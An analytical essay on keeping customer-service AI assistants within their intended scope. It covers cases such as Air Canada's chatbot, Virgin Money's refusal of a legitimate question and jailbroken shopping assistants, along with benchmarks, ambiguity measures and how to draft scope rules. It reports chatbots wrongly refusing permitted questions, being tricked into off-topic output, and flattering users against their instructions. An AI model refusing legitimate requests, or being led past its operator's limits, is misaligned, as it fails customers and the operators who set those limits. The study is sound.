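Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, attracted similar attention that month, when a user posted its answer to a question about turning sensor readings into data for robots. A Tom's Hardware reporter then tried other questions for the article *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*. Rufus explained how x86 and ARM computer chips differ, but most of the other attempts failed. A reader objected that the chip question was reasonable for somebody choosing a computer, in which case the reporter's clearest success was not a scope violation.

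The US government launched an assistant on America.gov on September 29, 2026, to help people find federal information and services. *The US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem* (Dent, 2026) reports that the assistant would rewrite the poem shown at the end of the game Minecraft and then deny having done so. The assistant also contradicted President Trump's claims about the 2020 election. A day later it stopped answering some political questions, according to New Vision's *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The Straits Times' article of the same title (2026) notes that it continued to correct other claims by Trump.

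The election answers are missing from the table because their classification depends on the scope rule. If the rule excluded political disputes from the start, the first answers violated it. If it allowed factual questions about elections, the later failures to answer were false refusals. The government may also have changed the rule overnight, in which case the assistant could have been right both times.

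### Air Canada and other wrong answers within scope

A scope limit would have helped least in the best-documented case. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Under the airline's actual policy, passengers could not claim the rate after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but the airline would not pay.

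In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for information from its chatbot, but the tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Although the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

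Moffatt's question and the chatbot's reply were both about Air Canada's fares, so neither a scope gate nor a topic check on the output would have stopped them. To catch the error, the airline needed an accuracy check, such as comparing the draft reply with the policy page it linked to. Air Canada could also have excluded bereavement fares from the assistant's scope, but then Moffatt would have had to find the answer elsewhere.

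The tribunal's reasoning could make a bank liable for a wrong mortgage quote from an assistant meant only for card questions. But the tribunal did not address correct answers to unrelated questions, so its decision is weak support for the idea that a poem or piece of code creates liability. The decision is also weak evidence about language models, because Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of system its chatbot was.

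Advocates of scope limits sometimes overlook the difference between answering an off-topic question and answering an on-topic question wrongly. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues argue that confining models to their intended subjects would reduce several risks, and one of their examples is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which gave false information about tenants' rights. A city's information service should presumably answer questions about housing law, so a topic limit would have let those questions through.

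Amazon's Rufus shows how an operator can replace one error with another. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's Unhelpful AI Shopping Assistant* found an early version too cautious about recommending products to be useful. Customers who asked for a recommendation got links to search results. Amazon later had the assistant suggest five specific products, and Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's Shopping AI Is Confident and Wrong* found that the suggestions were often poor. Product recommendations were in scope throughout, and only how readily the assistant recommended specific products changed.

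### Legitimate questions turned away

In January 2025, the financial commentator David Birch asked a Virgin Money chatbot whether he could merge two of the bank's tax-free savings accounts. The chatbot told him not to use "words like that" and threatened to end the chat, apparently because his question contained the word "virgin". *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’* (Hogg, 2025) reports that the bank apologized, confirmed that he could merge the accounts and removed the chatbot. The bank said the cause was more complicated than a ban on a single word.

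The chatbot was an older system with basic language processing, and the bank's newer assistant, Redi, did not repeat the mistake, so the case is poor evidence about language models. But operators still put simple filters in front of language models. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, runs on Anthropic's Claude models. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, a description published by DSIT, the department responsible for it, the system rejects any question containing text that looks like an email address, a phone number or a card number. This protects personal data, but it would also block someone who pastes in the sender's address from a suspicious email to ask whether the tax office really sent it.

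DPD's chatbot also failed to answer questions, although few people remember the case for that. In January 2024, a customer who could not get through to a human asked the chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was. In his post, which CX Foundation reproduces, he complained that the chatbot was "utterly useless at answering any queries" before he mentioned the poem. DPD blamed a faulty update for the chatbot's behaviour.

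Some operators find false refusals before customers do. Uber did so when it tested its gate in shadow mode, as described earlier. Airbnb also used shadow mode to discover that a filter configuration would have blocked too many legitimate messages, according to QCon San Francisco's *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026), a summary of a talk by an Airbnb engineer. The summary does not include the number of messages affected.

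### The figures that operators publish

Operators need the base rate of out-of-scope requests to predict a gate's mistakes. None of the operators in these cases appears to have published that rate or a false refusal rate measured after launch.

The Government Digital Service, which built GOV.UK Chat, tested the assistant in two public pilots, in which about 10,800 people asked 26,508 questions (*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). It reports that the assistant now answers 88% of in-scope questions and that 90% of its answers are accurate. If the accuracy figure applies to those same questions, the assistant answers 79 of every 100 in-scope questions accurately and 9 inaccurately, and leaves 12 unanswered. Many of the inaccurate answers are merely incomplete.

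Not all of the 12 unanswered questions went unanswered because a gate made a mistake. In the first pilot, the assistant sometimes gave no answer because a question was ambiguous, so the developers had it ask users what they meant. In other cases, published government guidance may not cover the point. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the assistant can then give a partial answer, which makes the distinction between answering and declining less clear.

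The pilots also included 508 attempts to trick the assistant into an inappropriate or harmful response, and the developers say that its safeguards stopped all of them. If each attempt was one question, these made up about 1.9% of the questions. That share excludes innocent out-of-scope questions, such as a request for a recipe. The result also doesn't prove that the safeguards are perfect. If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, a true success rate of about 0.6% would still give about a 5% chance that all 508 would fail. The count would also miss any attack that succeeded without anyone noticing.

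The pilot report says users asked 2,670 questions in the second pilot, and the team reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope ones. The rest were not necessarily out of scope, since the team may have reviewed only a sample. By May 2026, users had sent another 15,000 questions after a limited launch, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). The article lists the most popular subjects, such as tax and driving, but doesn't give the share of unrelated questions.

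Commercial operators and their suppliers usually publish figures on labour saved. LivePerson's *Driving OPEX savings and exceptional CX with Pepper, the Chipotle AI bot* (2024) advertises 70% "containment", which usually means the share of conversations that end without a human agent. Virgin Money's *Redi now on current account* reports that Redi resolves more than half of its conversations with credit card customers without passing them to a colleague. Conversations with either kind of scope error can still count as contained. Someone who gets free Python code from Pepper doesn't need an agent, and a customer who gives up after a false refusal may never reach one.

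Fullpath's figures concern a burst of deliberate misuse. Horwitz counts 3,000 attempts to make the company's chatbots say silly things, of which 99% failed. The roughly 30 that succeeded were enough to make the dealership famous. Horwitz adds that real shoppers do not behave this way. That is probably true normally, but a trick that spreads online can suddenly raise the share of out-of-scope requests, which changes the best threshold.

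### What case reports leave out

A case report can show that a failure is possible and sometimes how much harm it did. The only payment ordered in these cases was for a wrong answer to an in-scope question. For the unrelated poems and code, the reports describe embarrassment, repair work and an unknown computing bill. An operator therefore has little reason to estimate a high loss from answering harmless requests that are far out of scope. Answering a request just outside the scope can cause a much larger loss. CX Foundation similarly reserves serious concern for failures that involve prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice.

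Case reports cannot show how often an assistant fails, because they rarely count its successes. More than 300 million customers used Amazon's Rufus in 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), so a few screenshots of failures are compatible with almost any error rate. Failed attempts to reproduce an incident also get less attention than the incident. After the Chevrolet story, Motor1 journalists tried and failed to buy a Ford Bronco for a dollar from other dealers' chatbots (*We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*).

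The selection of reported cases also favours amusing violations over ordinary refusals, which customers have little reason to post about. CX Foundation's article covers failures at seven companies, and it presents only Virgin Money's as a refusal to answer a legitimate question. Even that refusal became news because the bank's assistant had objected to the bank's own name.

Published reports could make false refusals look much rarer than violations even when they are more common. In the earlier example with 5% of requests out of scope, the bank's assistant had 50 violations and 190 false refusals. If customers posted one violation in ten online and one false refusal in a thousand, the public would see about five violations and most likely no false refusals.

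A similar bias may explain why so many of the cases involve poems and code, even though the theory predicts more violations on requests close to the allowed topics. A bank's card assistant that quotes a mortgage rate seems to be doing its job. The customer has no reason to complain, so the bank may learn of the violation only by reading its logs.

Retellings can also misdescribe an error. CX Foundation says the Air Canada chatbot promised a discount that was no longer available. The tribunal's decision shows that the discount existed and that the chatbot was wrong about when passengers could claim it.

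Reports are even less informative about remedies. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access To ChatGPT* describes tests done about a day after the Chevrolet story broke, in which Fullpath's chatbots refused every question unrelated to cars, and even questions with a weak link to them. The reporters could not confirm that the original screenshots were genuine, so they had no reliable baseline. They also looked only for violations, so their test would not have revealed whether the stricter chatbots had begun to turn away customers who asked about car loans.

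## Requests that the scope rule leaves unclear

Open-set recognition assumes that every input has a correct label, even when the classifier gets it wrong. For example, a system trained only on cats and dogs should reject a photograph of a giraffe. But a written rule determines whether a request to an assistant is in scope, and it leaves some requests without a clear label.

### Why a request may lack a single label

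The bank's scope rule leaves unclear whether the assistant should answer "Is my annual card fee tax-deductible?", which is about a card fee but asks for tax advice. Until the bank decides which of these determines scope, nobody can say whether answering would be a scope violation or declining would be a false refusal.

A message can also mix allowed and disallowed parts. Some are easy to split, such as a question about a lost card followed by one about mortgage rates, although even the best model that Liu and colleagues tested made errors on 13% of such questions. Others are harder, such as "My card fee is £60 a year. Should I cancel the card and put the money towards my mortgage?" If a gate handles only whole messages, blocking this one turns away an allowed question about the fee, and passing it leaves the assistant to separate the parts. In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells models to say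 so when they cannot carry out one instruction, and then to attempt the others. Under this rule, the assistant would explain the fee and say that it cannot advise on the mortgage.

In other cases, the label depends on something outside the message. "And over five years?" is in scope after a question about the annual card fee but not after one about a mortgage. "What is 2.75% of £640?" is in scope if the customer is checking a fee for using a card abroad but not if they are doing homework, although the answer is £17.60 in both cases.

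Developers can treat the whole conversation as the input, which gives "And over five years?" a definite label again. The model must still recognize whether the customer has changed the subject. When it cannot tell, OpenAI wants it to assume the earlier context still applies if that is plausible, based on cues such as the time between messages. The customer's purpose is harder to handle, because the customer may never mention it.

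### Uncertainty about the request and about the rule

An assistant can be unsure what a customer is asking for, or unsure whether the bank allows it. To separate the two, suppose the rule has several possible readings. Let w_m be the probability that the bank would choose reading m, and q_m the probability that the request is out of scope under that reading. The overall probability that it is out of scope is q = Σ w_m·q_m, and its variance splits into two parts:

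q(1 − q) = Σ w_m·q_m(1 − q_m) + Σ w_m(q_m − q)².

The first sum measures uncertainty about the request, and the second measures uncertainty about the rule. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the bank would decide by the subject of the question and a 40% chance that it would decide by the kind of advice in the answer, and that 40% of customers who ask when their next payment is due mean a mortgage payment.

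| Request | q if the subject decides | q if the advice decides | Overall q | Uncertainty about the request | Uncertainty about the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When is my next payment due?" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 |
| "Is my annual card fee tax-deductible?" | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 |

Both requests have a q of 0.4, so Chow's rule with the bank's limit of 0.2 would decline both. A better detector, perhaps one that knows which products the customer has, would move the first q towards 0 or 1 but leave the second at 0.4, because the customer's meaning is already clear. Asking the customer a question, such as "Do you mean your card or your mortgage?", would also resolve only the first request, because customers can't tell the assistant what the bank permits.

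Some uncertainty about the request may remain however good the detector is. If 30% of the people who type "What is 2.75% of £640?" are doing homework, the best estimate a detector can make from those words alone is q = 0.3. To learn more, the assistant would have to ask, which would probably annoy the customer more than a quick answer would harm the bank.

Uncertainty about the rule also limits how precisely an operator can measure a gate. Suppose 300 of the bank's 10,000 requests are disputed and its reviewers split 60–40 on each. If a randomly chosen reviewer labels each request, a gate that always matches the majority and makes no other mistakes will still appear wrong 120 times. That is half the 240 mistakes the bank's gate made in the earlier example with a 5% base rate.

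### A permission is not a statistical class

Statistical detectors rely on patterns that inputs of the same class share, but the operator decides which requests are allowed and can change that decision while the requests stay the same. If the bank adds mortgages to the assistant's scope on Monday, "What would a 20-year mortgage cost me?" becomes an allowed request, even though its wording and vector haven't changed.

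How foreign a request looks and whether the bank allows it are therefore separate properties:

| | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | "How do I block my card?" | "Can you raise my card limit?" |
| Looks foreign | "plastic's gone walkabout, kill it pls" | "Write me a poem about autumn." |

A detector that flags foreign-looking text can handle the blocking question and the poem. But no threshold will let it accept the slang and also reject the request for a higher limit, because the slang looks more foreign than the request.

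The experiments by Li and colleagues contain both kinds of mistake. The distance score described earlier rejected every paraphrase of allowed bank questions. When they allowed 38 of Banking77's intents and forbade the other 39, two other standard scores, cosine similarity and Energy, each had an AUROC of 0.42. This means a random forbidden question scored as more foreign than a random allowed one only 42% of the time, worse than chance. The split is artificial, but it isolates the problem because the allowed questions contain no information about where the researchers drew the line.

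Labelled examples from both sides can supply that information. In the same comparison, the linear readout trained on such examples reached 0.96, but it reached only 0.45 in the paper's other experiment on these intents. A simpler version, which places each question on a line from the average allowed question to the average forbidden one, reached 0.70. Li and colleagues conclude that one direction is not enough for such fine boundaries. When the rule is unclear, examples help only if someone at the bank has decided which questions it allows before labelling them. If reviewers labelled a thousand tax questions inconsistently, a gate trained on them would reproduce the inconsistency.

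### Disputed requests in OffTopicEval

Benchmark designers have good reason to remove disputed requests, because benchmarks need reliable labels. When Lei and colleagues built the in-scope set for OffTopicEval, they replaced questions that annotators judged out of scope and kept only those on which all three annotators agreed. The set therefore leaves out questions like the one about tax, and the benchmark's acceptance rates describe only clear cases. If a tenth of a bank's card questions are disputed, a model that answers 99% of the clear ones and half of the disputed ones would answer about 94% of all card questions. Its acceptance rate on the benchmark would be 99%.

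In labeling the disguised requests, Lei and colleagues also assume that an out-of-scope request stays out of scope if rewording preserves its content. They define a request's content as the minimum information needed to get the same response. They had Mistral 24B check that rewording preserved this content, and the average score was 98.55%.

This works for a virology question disguised as a banking task, but it fails when the user's purpose matters. "What is 2.75% of £640?" is out of scope as an exam question. "My card has a 2.75% fee abroad and I spent £640. What will I pay?" needs the same calculation and has the same answer, but the bank would want the assistant to help. A few of the benchmark's disguised maths questions may also be debatable, so a model that answers one has not necessarily misjudged the scope.

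### Whether a capable model can judge intent

The bank might not need to settle every case if it uses a capable model. A gate compares vectors, but a language model can read the scope rule, consider why a bank would write it and infer what the bank would have wanted, as a good employee does with incomplete instructions. OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent behind an instruction and the plausible goals of the developer who wrote it.

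Some evidence supports this view. In OffTopicEval, two closed models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined at least 95% of both direct and disguised requests, although no system prompt listed them. The open models declined far fewer of the disguised ones. Better models have also made some written guidance unnecessary. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to show working before answering a difficult calculation, which newer models do without being told.

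OpenAI rejects the idea that capable models need only a few broad goals. It accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but argues that intelligence does not determine how to trade off values against each other. It adds that a model has access only to the current interaction and rarely has information about the user's full situation or the safeguards that exist elsewhere.

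A model might reasonably guess that a bank would rather avoid tax advice, but banks can differ. Suppose two banks use the same prompt, and only one would let its assistant explain the usual tax treatment of card fees. A model that reads only the prompt and the question can't tell the banks apart, so any fixed response will be wrong for one of them. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the prompt doesn't include the bank's decision.

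### How much models disagree about written rules

If capable models could always infer what a specification requires, they should largely agree about it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested this with requests that force a choice between two values. One request was for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve a company's IT costs.

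*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* starts with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations. Three models wrote requests based on 150,000 random pairs of these values. Further versions were written in which the user already favours one of the two values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which about 300,000 varied ones were selected. Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

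Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value on a scale from 0 to 6. For each scenario, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger one to measure disagreement, counting 1.5 or more as high. Six scores of 2 and six of 5 give exactly 1.5, while eleven scores of 3 and one of 6 give about 0.8. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement among most of the models, and over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two.

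Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different behaviour. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, using a majority vote of three judge models. They sampled 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups and counted a reply as a failure if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous:

| Scenarios | All five models comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
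|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The rise in the middle column is unsurprising, because five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one. The last column is better evidence of a flaw in the specification. Five different answers should also be more likely to include one that complies, yet it became more common for all five to fail. When the researchers read such cases, they found conflicting principles, such as assuming that users mean well and withholding information that might be dangerous. Even so, at least one model gave an acceptable answer in about 95% of the scenarios in the bottom row.

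The judges also disagreed with one another. Across 5,000 replies, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Any two of them agreed on about 72% of replies on average. Judges who flagged 40% of replies at random would agree 52% of the time, so the agreement beyond chance, Fleiss' kappa, is

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This has a large effect on measured failure rates. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five OpenAI models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if an objection from any one judge was enough.

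One dispute closely resembles the bank's tax question. A user asked for a bank's method of assessing loan applications, and the model gave a simplified teaching example. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the reply as educational, while o3 marked it as financial advice without the necessary disclaimer. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements themselves and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the specification rather than oversights.

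The study tested conflicts between values, not limits on topics, and its scenarios were designed to be difficult, so ordinary card questions should cause much less disagreement. The models are also old. Still, the results suggest that an operator who changes models could change how its assistant treats unclear requests without editing the scope rule. Models from the same family also disagreed. After removing similar scenarios, the researchers still had 9,245 with high disagreement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

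*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports more encouraging results for simpler cases. Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, each aimed at one clause of the Model Spec. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Newer models generally complied more often, partly because OpenAI had changed the specification since training the older ones. These overall scores do not show how well the models handled off-topic requests.

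Guo and Wolfe's grader, GPT-5 Thinking, received the entire Model Spec and a short note on what compliance meant in the conversation being graded. They found that the notes made the grading more accurate, although in theory the specification should have been enough. Even with a long, carefully written document, a capable model still benefited from a person's decision about the specific case.

### Defaults for requests the operator did not mention

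A strict open-set system rejects anything outside its known classes. OpenAI and Anthropic give their models defaults that depend more on what the operator seems to want.

OpenAI's instructions come close to the open-set default when a request is plainly unrelated to the assistant's job, as in the example of the recipe app and the sports news. When the user's intent is unclear, however, OpenAI says the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. The model should be more cautious when it can take actions, because a misunderstanding may be hard to reverse. These instructions are from the October 2025 version of the specification. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, including a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, but no change to the treatment of off-topic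 requests.

Anthropic leans towards having Claude answer by default. When an operator's prompt neither covers nor excludes a request, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to help within the spirit of the prompt.

Suppose the bank's prompt said only "You are our card-support assistant", and a customer asked how to change the address on an account. A gate trained on the three card topics should reject the question. Claude would probably be expected to help, since most banks would welcome it. OpenAI's guidance is less clear, because the question fits the purpose of customer support but not the narrower subject of cards. Adding "decline everything else" to the prompt would settle the address question, but the tax question would still be unclear because it is partly about a card fee.

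Both companies describe their documents as goals that their models do not always meet. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may differ from the constitution, and OpenAI usually writes its specification to be up to three months ahead of its models. An operator that relies on a default therefore needs to check how its chosen model behaves.

The better default depends on what customers ask and how well the model judges the operator's wishes. Suppose the bank receives 100 requests that its prompt does not mention, and it would have allowed 70 of them. If a false refusal counts as 1 penalty point and a violation as 4, rejecting every request scores 70 points and answering every request scores 30 × 4 = 120. A model that judges 90% of each kind correctly makes 7 false refusals and 3 violations, for a total of 19 points. At 60% accuracy the total rises to 76, which is worse than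 rejecting everything. Relying on the model's judgement is better than rejecting everything only if the model is right more than about 63% of the time.

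## How to write scope rules that can be enforced and tested

A scope rule is enforceable if independent readers label most requests the same way, the assistant or its gate can distinguish in-scope from out-of-scope requests, and the operator can measure the failures. The bank's first attempt, "only discuss card support", fails the first condition because colleagues could reasonably disagree about whether the tax question is in scope.

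### Checking whether a rule is enforceable

The bank can check for agreement before it builds anything. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask readers whether a rule permits each of a set of cases and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A reader who thinks the rule only permits the case counts as 1, one who thinks it only prohibits the case counts as 0, and one who thinks it does neither counts as 0.5. If x is the average over all readers, the ambiguity of the rule for that case is

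4x(1 − x),

which ranges from 0 to 1. If four of ten colleagues think the rule permits the tax question and six think it prohibits it, the ambiguity is 4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.96. The measure also detects gaps. Suppose the prompt reads only "You are our card-support assistant", and all ten readers think that it neither permits nor prohibits a question about changing an address. They agree with one another, but x is 0.5 and the ambiguity is 1, because the rule does not settle the case.

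Obvious cases would make any rule look clear, so Dong and colleagues gave a model pairs of policies and asked it to invent cases that comply with one and violate the other. The bank could do the same with two drafts of its rule. The researchers also tried simulated readers, whose scores correlated substantially with people's scores on university speech policies, the only domain where they compared the two. When they asked a model directly how ambiguous a policy was, the method failed on policies written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were. Simulated readers could help the bank screen drafts, but its own staff should label the final cases.

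Language models also disagree about how to apply broad rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether replies complied with 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the cases.

Better instructions can reduce such disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified political texts themselves, then rewrote the instructions for one task to add clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They had already seen the texts, so new readers might have gained less. Most of the recent language models also agreed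 with them more after the change, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B agreed less. An operator that uses a small model as a gate should check that the model can handle the longer rule.

A rule that is clear to people may still draw a distinction too fine for the system that enforces it. To test this, the bank needs to measure the acceptance rate for card questions and the refusal rate for near out-of-scope requests at the same setting.

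Failures are easiest to measure when a reviewer can recognize them in a transcript. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) compared 17,930 turns of conversation with the system prompt of a career-advice agent built on GPT-4o. The agent kept to a limit on the length of its replies, but it praised users in half of its turns despite an instruction not to flatter them, and it almost never offered the gentle challenges the prompt required. They advise designers to write rules that can be verified from transcripts, and then to verify them. By that standard, "do not quote a mortgage rate" is better than "stay focused on cards". Such rules make failures easier to find, but the study does not show that they make failures rarer.

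A rule can meet all three conditions and still be bad. "Answer only messages that contain the word 'card'" would produce perfect agreement, and a simple program could enforce it. But it would also admit mortgage questions that mention paying by card, and turn away a customer who writes "my Visa is gone". Nakamura and colleagues describe the same problem with keyword counts, which are easy to replicate but often miss the concept the researcher wants to measure.

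### Rewriting the card-support rule

The experiment in which Lei and colleagues built up system prompts section by section is a useful guide to what each part of a rule does. Averaged over their five open models, and again assuming that they added the sections in the published order, the changes in percentage points were:

| Section added | In-scope answered | Direct declined | Disguised declined |
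|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed behaviour | −0.4 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Forbidden behaviour | +0.7 | +5.5 | +3.7 |
| Defences | −2.0 | +17.7 | +17.1 |
| Fallback reply | −3.9 | +6.1 | +6.9 |
| Examples | −1.4 | +0.8 | −2.8 |

The paper reports one of Llama's refusal rates as 84.64% in the table and 74.64% in the text. With the lower value, the fallback reply would add 4.1 points to direct refusals, and the examples would add 2.8.

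The bank's rewritten rule begins with the allowed tasks:

> Help customers with three things: blocking or replacing a lost or stolen card; explaining a card payment, including one that failed or that the customer does not recognize; and explaining card fees, including how much a fee will be.

In the experiment, listing allowed behaviour hardly changed what the models did. The list is more useful for helping people agree on labels, as the explicit inclusion rules may have done for Nakamura and colleagues. It also settles questions such as whether the assistant may work out a 2.75% fee on a £640 purchase abroad.

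Next come the nearest disallowed topics, with examples:

> Do not answer questions about mortgages, loans, savings, investments, insurance or tax, even if the customer mentions a card. For example, do not work out mortgage payments that a customer plans to make by card. If a customer asks whether a card fee is tax-deductible, explain the fee but not its tax treatment.

The list of topics is the best-supported step. Adding the section on forbidden behaviour raised both refusal rates in all five models and lowered the acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. The evidence for examples is mixed. They reduced refusals of disguised requests in four of the five models, but helped Claude Sonnet 4 and some small gates in the other experiments described earlier. The only support for the sentence about tax is the argument that it records a decision a model could not have inferred.

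The bank then needs a default for everything it has not listed:

> Do not answer requests about anything else. Say that you can help with lost cards, card payments and card fees, and link to the bank's help page. You may always respond to greetings, thanks and complaints, and to requests to speak to a person.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's defaults for unlisted requests differ, so stating a default makes the assistant's behaviour depend less on the choice of model. He and colleagues found that the five models they tested tended to read rules broadly. The models' judgements least resembled those produced by restrictive principles, such as the legal principle of adding nothing to what a text states. If the same tendency applies to scope rules, a model might treat an address change as card support. The closest test of a stated default is the fallback reply in the table, which raised both refusal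 rates but lowered the acceptance rate in every model. The bank should therefore check for new false refusals. The exception for greetings and complaints is based only on reasoning. Without it, an assistant that read the rules literally would have to decline a message such as "thank you".

For unclear requests, the rule adds a third outcome besides answering and declining:

> If a message could be about a card or another product, ask one question to find out which. If you still cannot tell, give the customer the service team's number.

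The earlier case for asking about an ambiguous message, such as "When is my next payment due?", rests on reasoning, but there is some evidence on whether models follow instructions to ask. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested prompts that told models to clarify ambiguous requests. Models sought clarification in 47% of replies under these prompts and 32% under others. The instruction had an effect, but the bank can't assume that its assistant will always ask when it should.

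The one-question limit is also based mainly on reasoning. Nepal and colleagues found that the users whom the career agent pressed most often for a decision ended up with the most doubt about their careers. Asking which product a customer means is much less demanding, so their finding is only a weak reason to expect harm from repeated questions.

Mixed requests get their own instruction:

> If only part of a message is allowed, answer that part and say which part you cannot help with.

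Liu and colleagues showed that models often make mistakes on mixed messages. That is a reason to give an instruction, but only reasoning supports this particular one. If the bank also uses a gate, the gate must let mixed messages through.

Finally, the bank sets target rates. These belong in its own records rather than the prompt, since models apply stated thresholds only roughly. With the earlier costs of 4 for a violation and 1 for a false refusal, and 5% of requests out of scope, the loss per 10,000 requests is

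9,500f + 2,000v,

where f is the false refusal rate and v the violation rate. Suppose managers accept a loss of 290. A false refusal rate of 2% uses up 190, which leaves 100 for violations, so v can be at most 5%. If the assistant could reduce f to 1%, v could be almost 10%. The arithmetic follows from the cost rule, but the managers have to choose the acceptable loss themselves.

### What clearer wording can change

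Clearer instructions may simply make a model refuse more. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with system prompts at three levels of clarity. The vague prompts named a priority, the explicit ones added conditions, and the most detailed ones also stated what to do when unsure. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured each model's tendency to refuse separately from its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

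Models became more willing to refuse with each increase in prompt clarity, but their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones did not reliably change. At the reported averages, a model would refuse 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones with a vague prompt, and 80% and 5.8% with the most detailed prompt. The evidence for the newest models is limited because the three closed models each answered only 28 to 30 different requests.

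These results concern safety, and scope may differ. A model has already learned to recognise dangerous requests, so a clearer safety prompt may add little. But a rule such as a particular bank's exclusion of tax questions has to come from the bank. This could explain why the list of forbidden behaviour in the experiment by Lei and colleagues raised refusals without lowering average acceptance, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

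The style of a rule may matter less than its content. A pilot for *ScopeBench* (2026) gave AI agents the same limits either as a short, casual message or as a formal brief with separate sections for what was in and out of scope. Violation rates did not differ significantly. The pilot could have missed a modest effect, but its result gives the bank little reason to rewrite its rule in legal language.

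Small edits can accidentally change what a rule means. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) lists six things to preserve when rewording a policy: the strength of words such as "must" and "should", the behaviour covered, the exceptions, who has to justify an action, the default when unsure, and how serious a risk must be before the policy applies. The first three and the default also apply to scope rules. If an editor shortens the bank's default to "focus on cards", the assistant has a new rule and the old test results no longer apply.

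### Where to draw the line

A boundary is easier to enforce where few requests fall near it, which is consistent with the theorems that require a gap. In one set of tests, Li and colleagues found that a gate separated travel from banking queries far better than it separated similar banking intents, though another of their experiments found a much smaller difference. They also note that a boundary may be clear in one model's internal representation and faint in another's, so the bank has to look for gaps with the model it plans to use.

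The bank can find difficult stretches of the boundary by having several models label a sample of requests. In the seven tasks on which the coders agreed best, Nakamura and colleagues found that two randomly drawn model labels conflicted 7.5% of the time when the three coders agreed and 25% of the time when the coders did not. Many conflicting labels for questions about repayments would suggest that the boundary runs through a cluster. The bank should leave out models that are bad at applying the rule, because their errors would look like ambiguity.

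The boundary that is easiest to enforce may not suit the bank. Suppose the bank wants the assistant to explain card repayments but not loan repayments. Customers use almost the same words for both. Each month they ask 300 questions about card repayments and 100 about loan repayments. An assistant that judges 85% of each kind correctly makes 45 false refusals and 15 violations. With each violation counted as four false refusals, the loss is 45 + 4 × 15 = 105.

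The bank could widen the scope to include loan repayments. Those 15 answers would no longer be violations, and customers with card questions would no longer be turned away by mistake. But the bank would become responsible for the accuracy of all its loan answers. If 3% of those 100 answers were wrong, at a cost of 10 each, the loss would be 30. At 12%, it would be 120, and widening the scope would be worse than keeping the difficult boundary.

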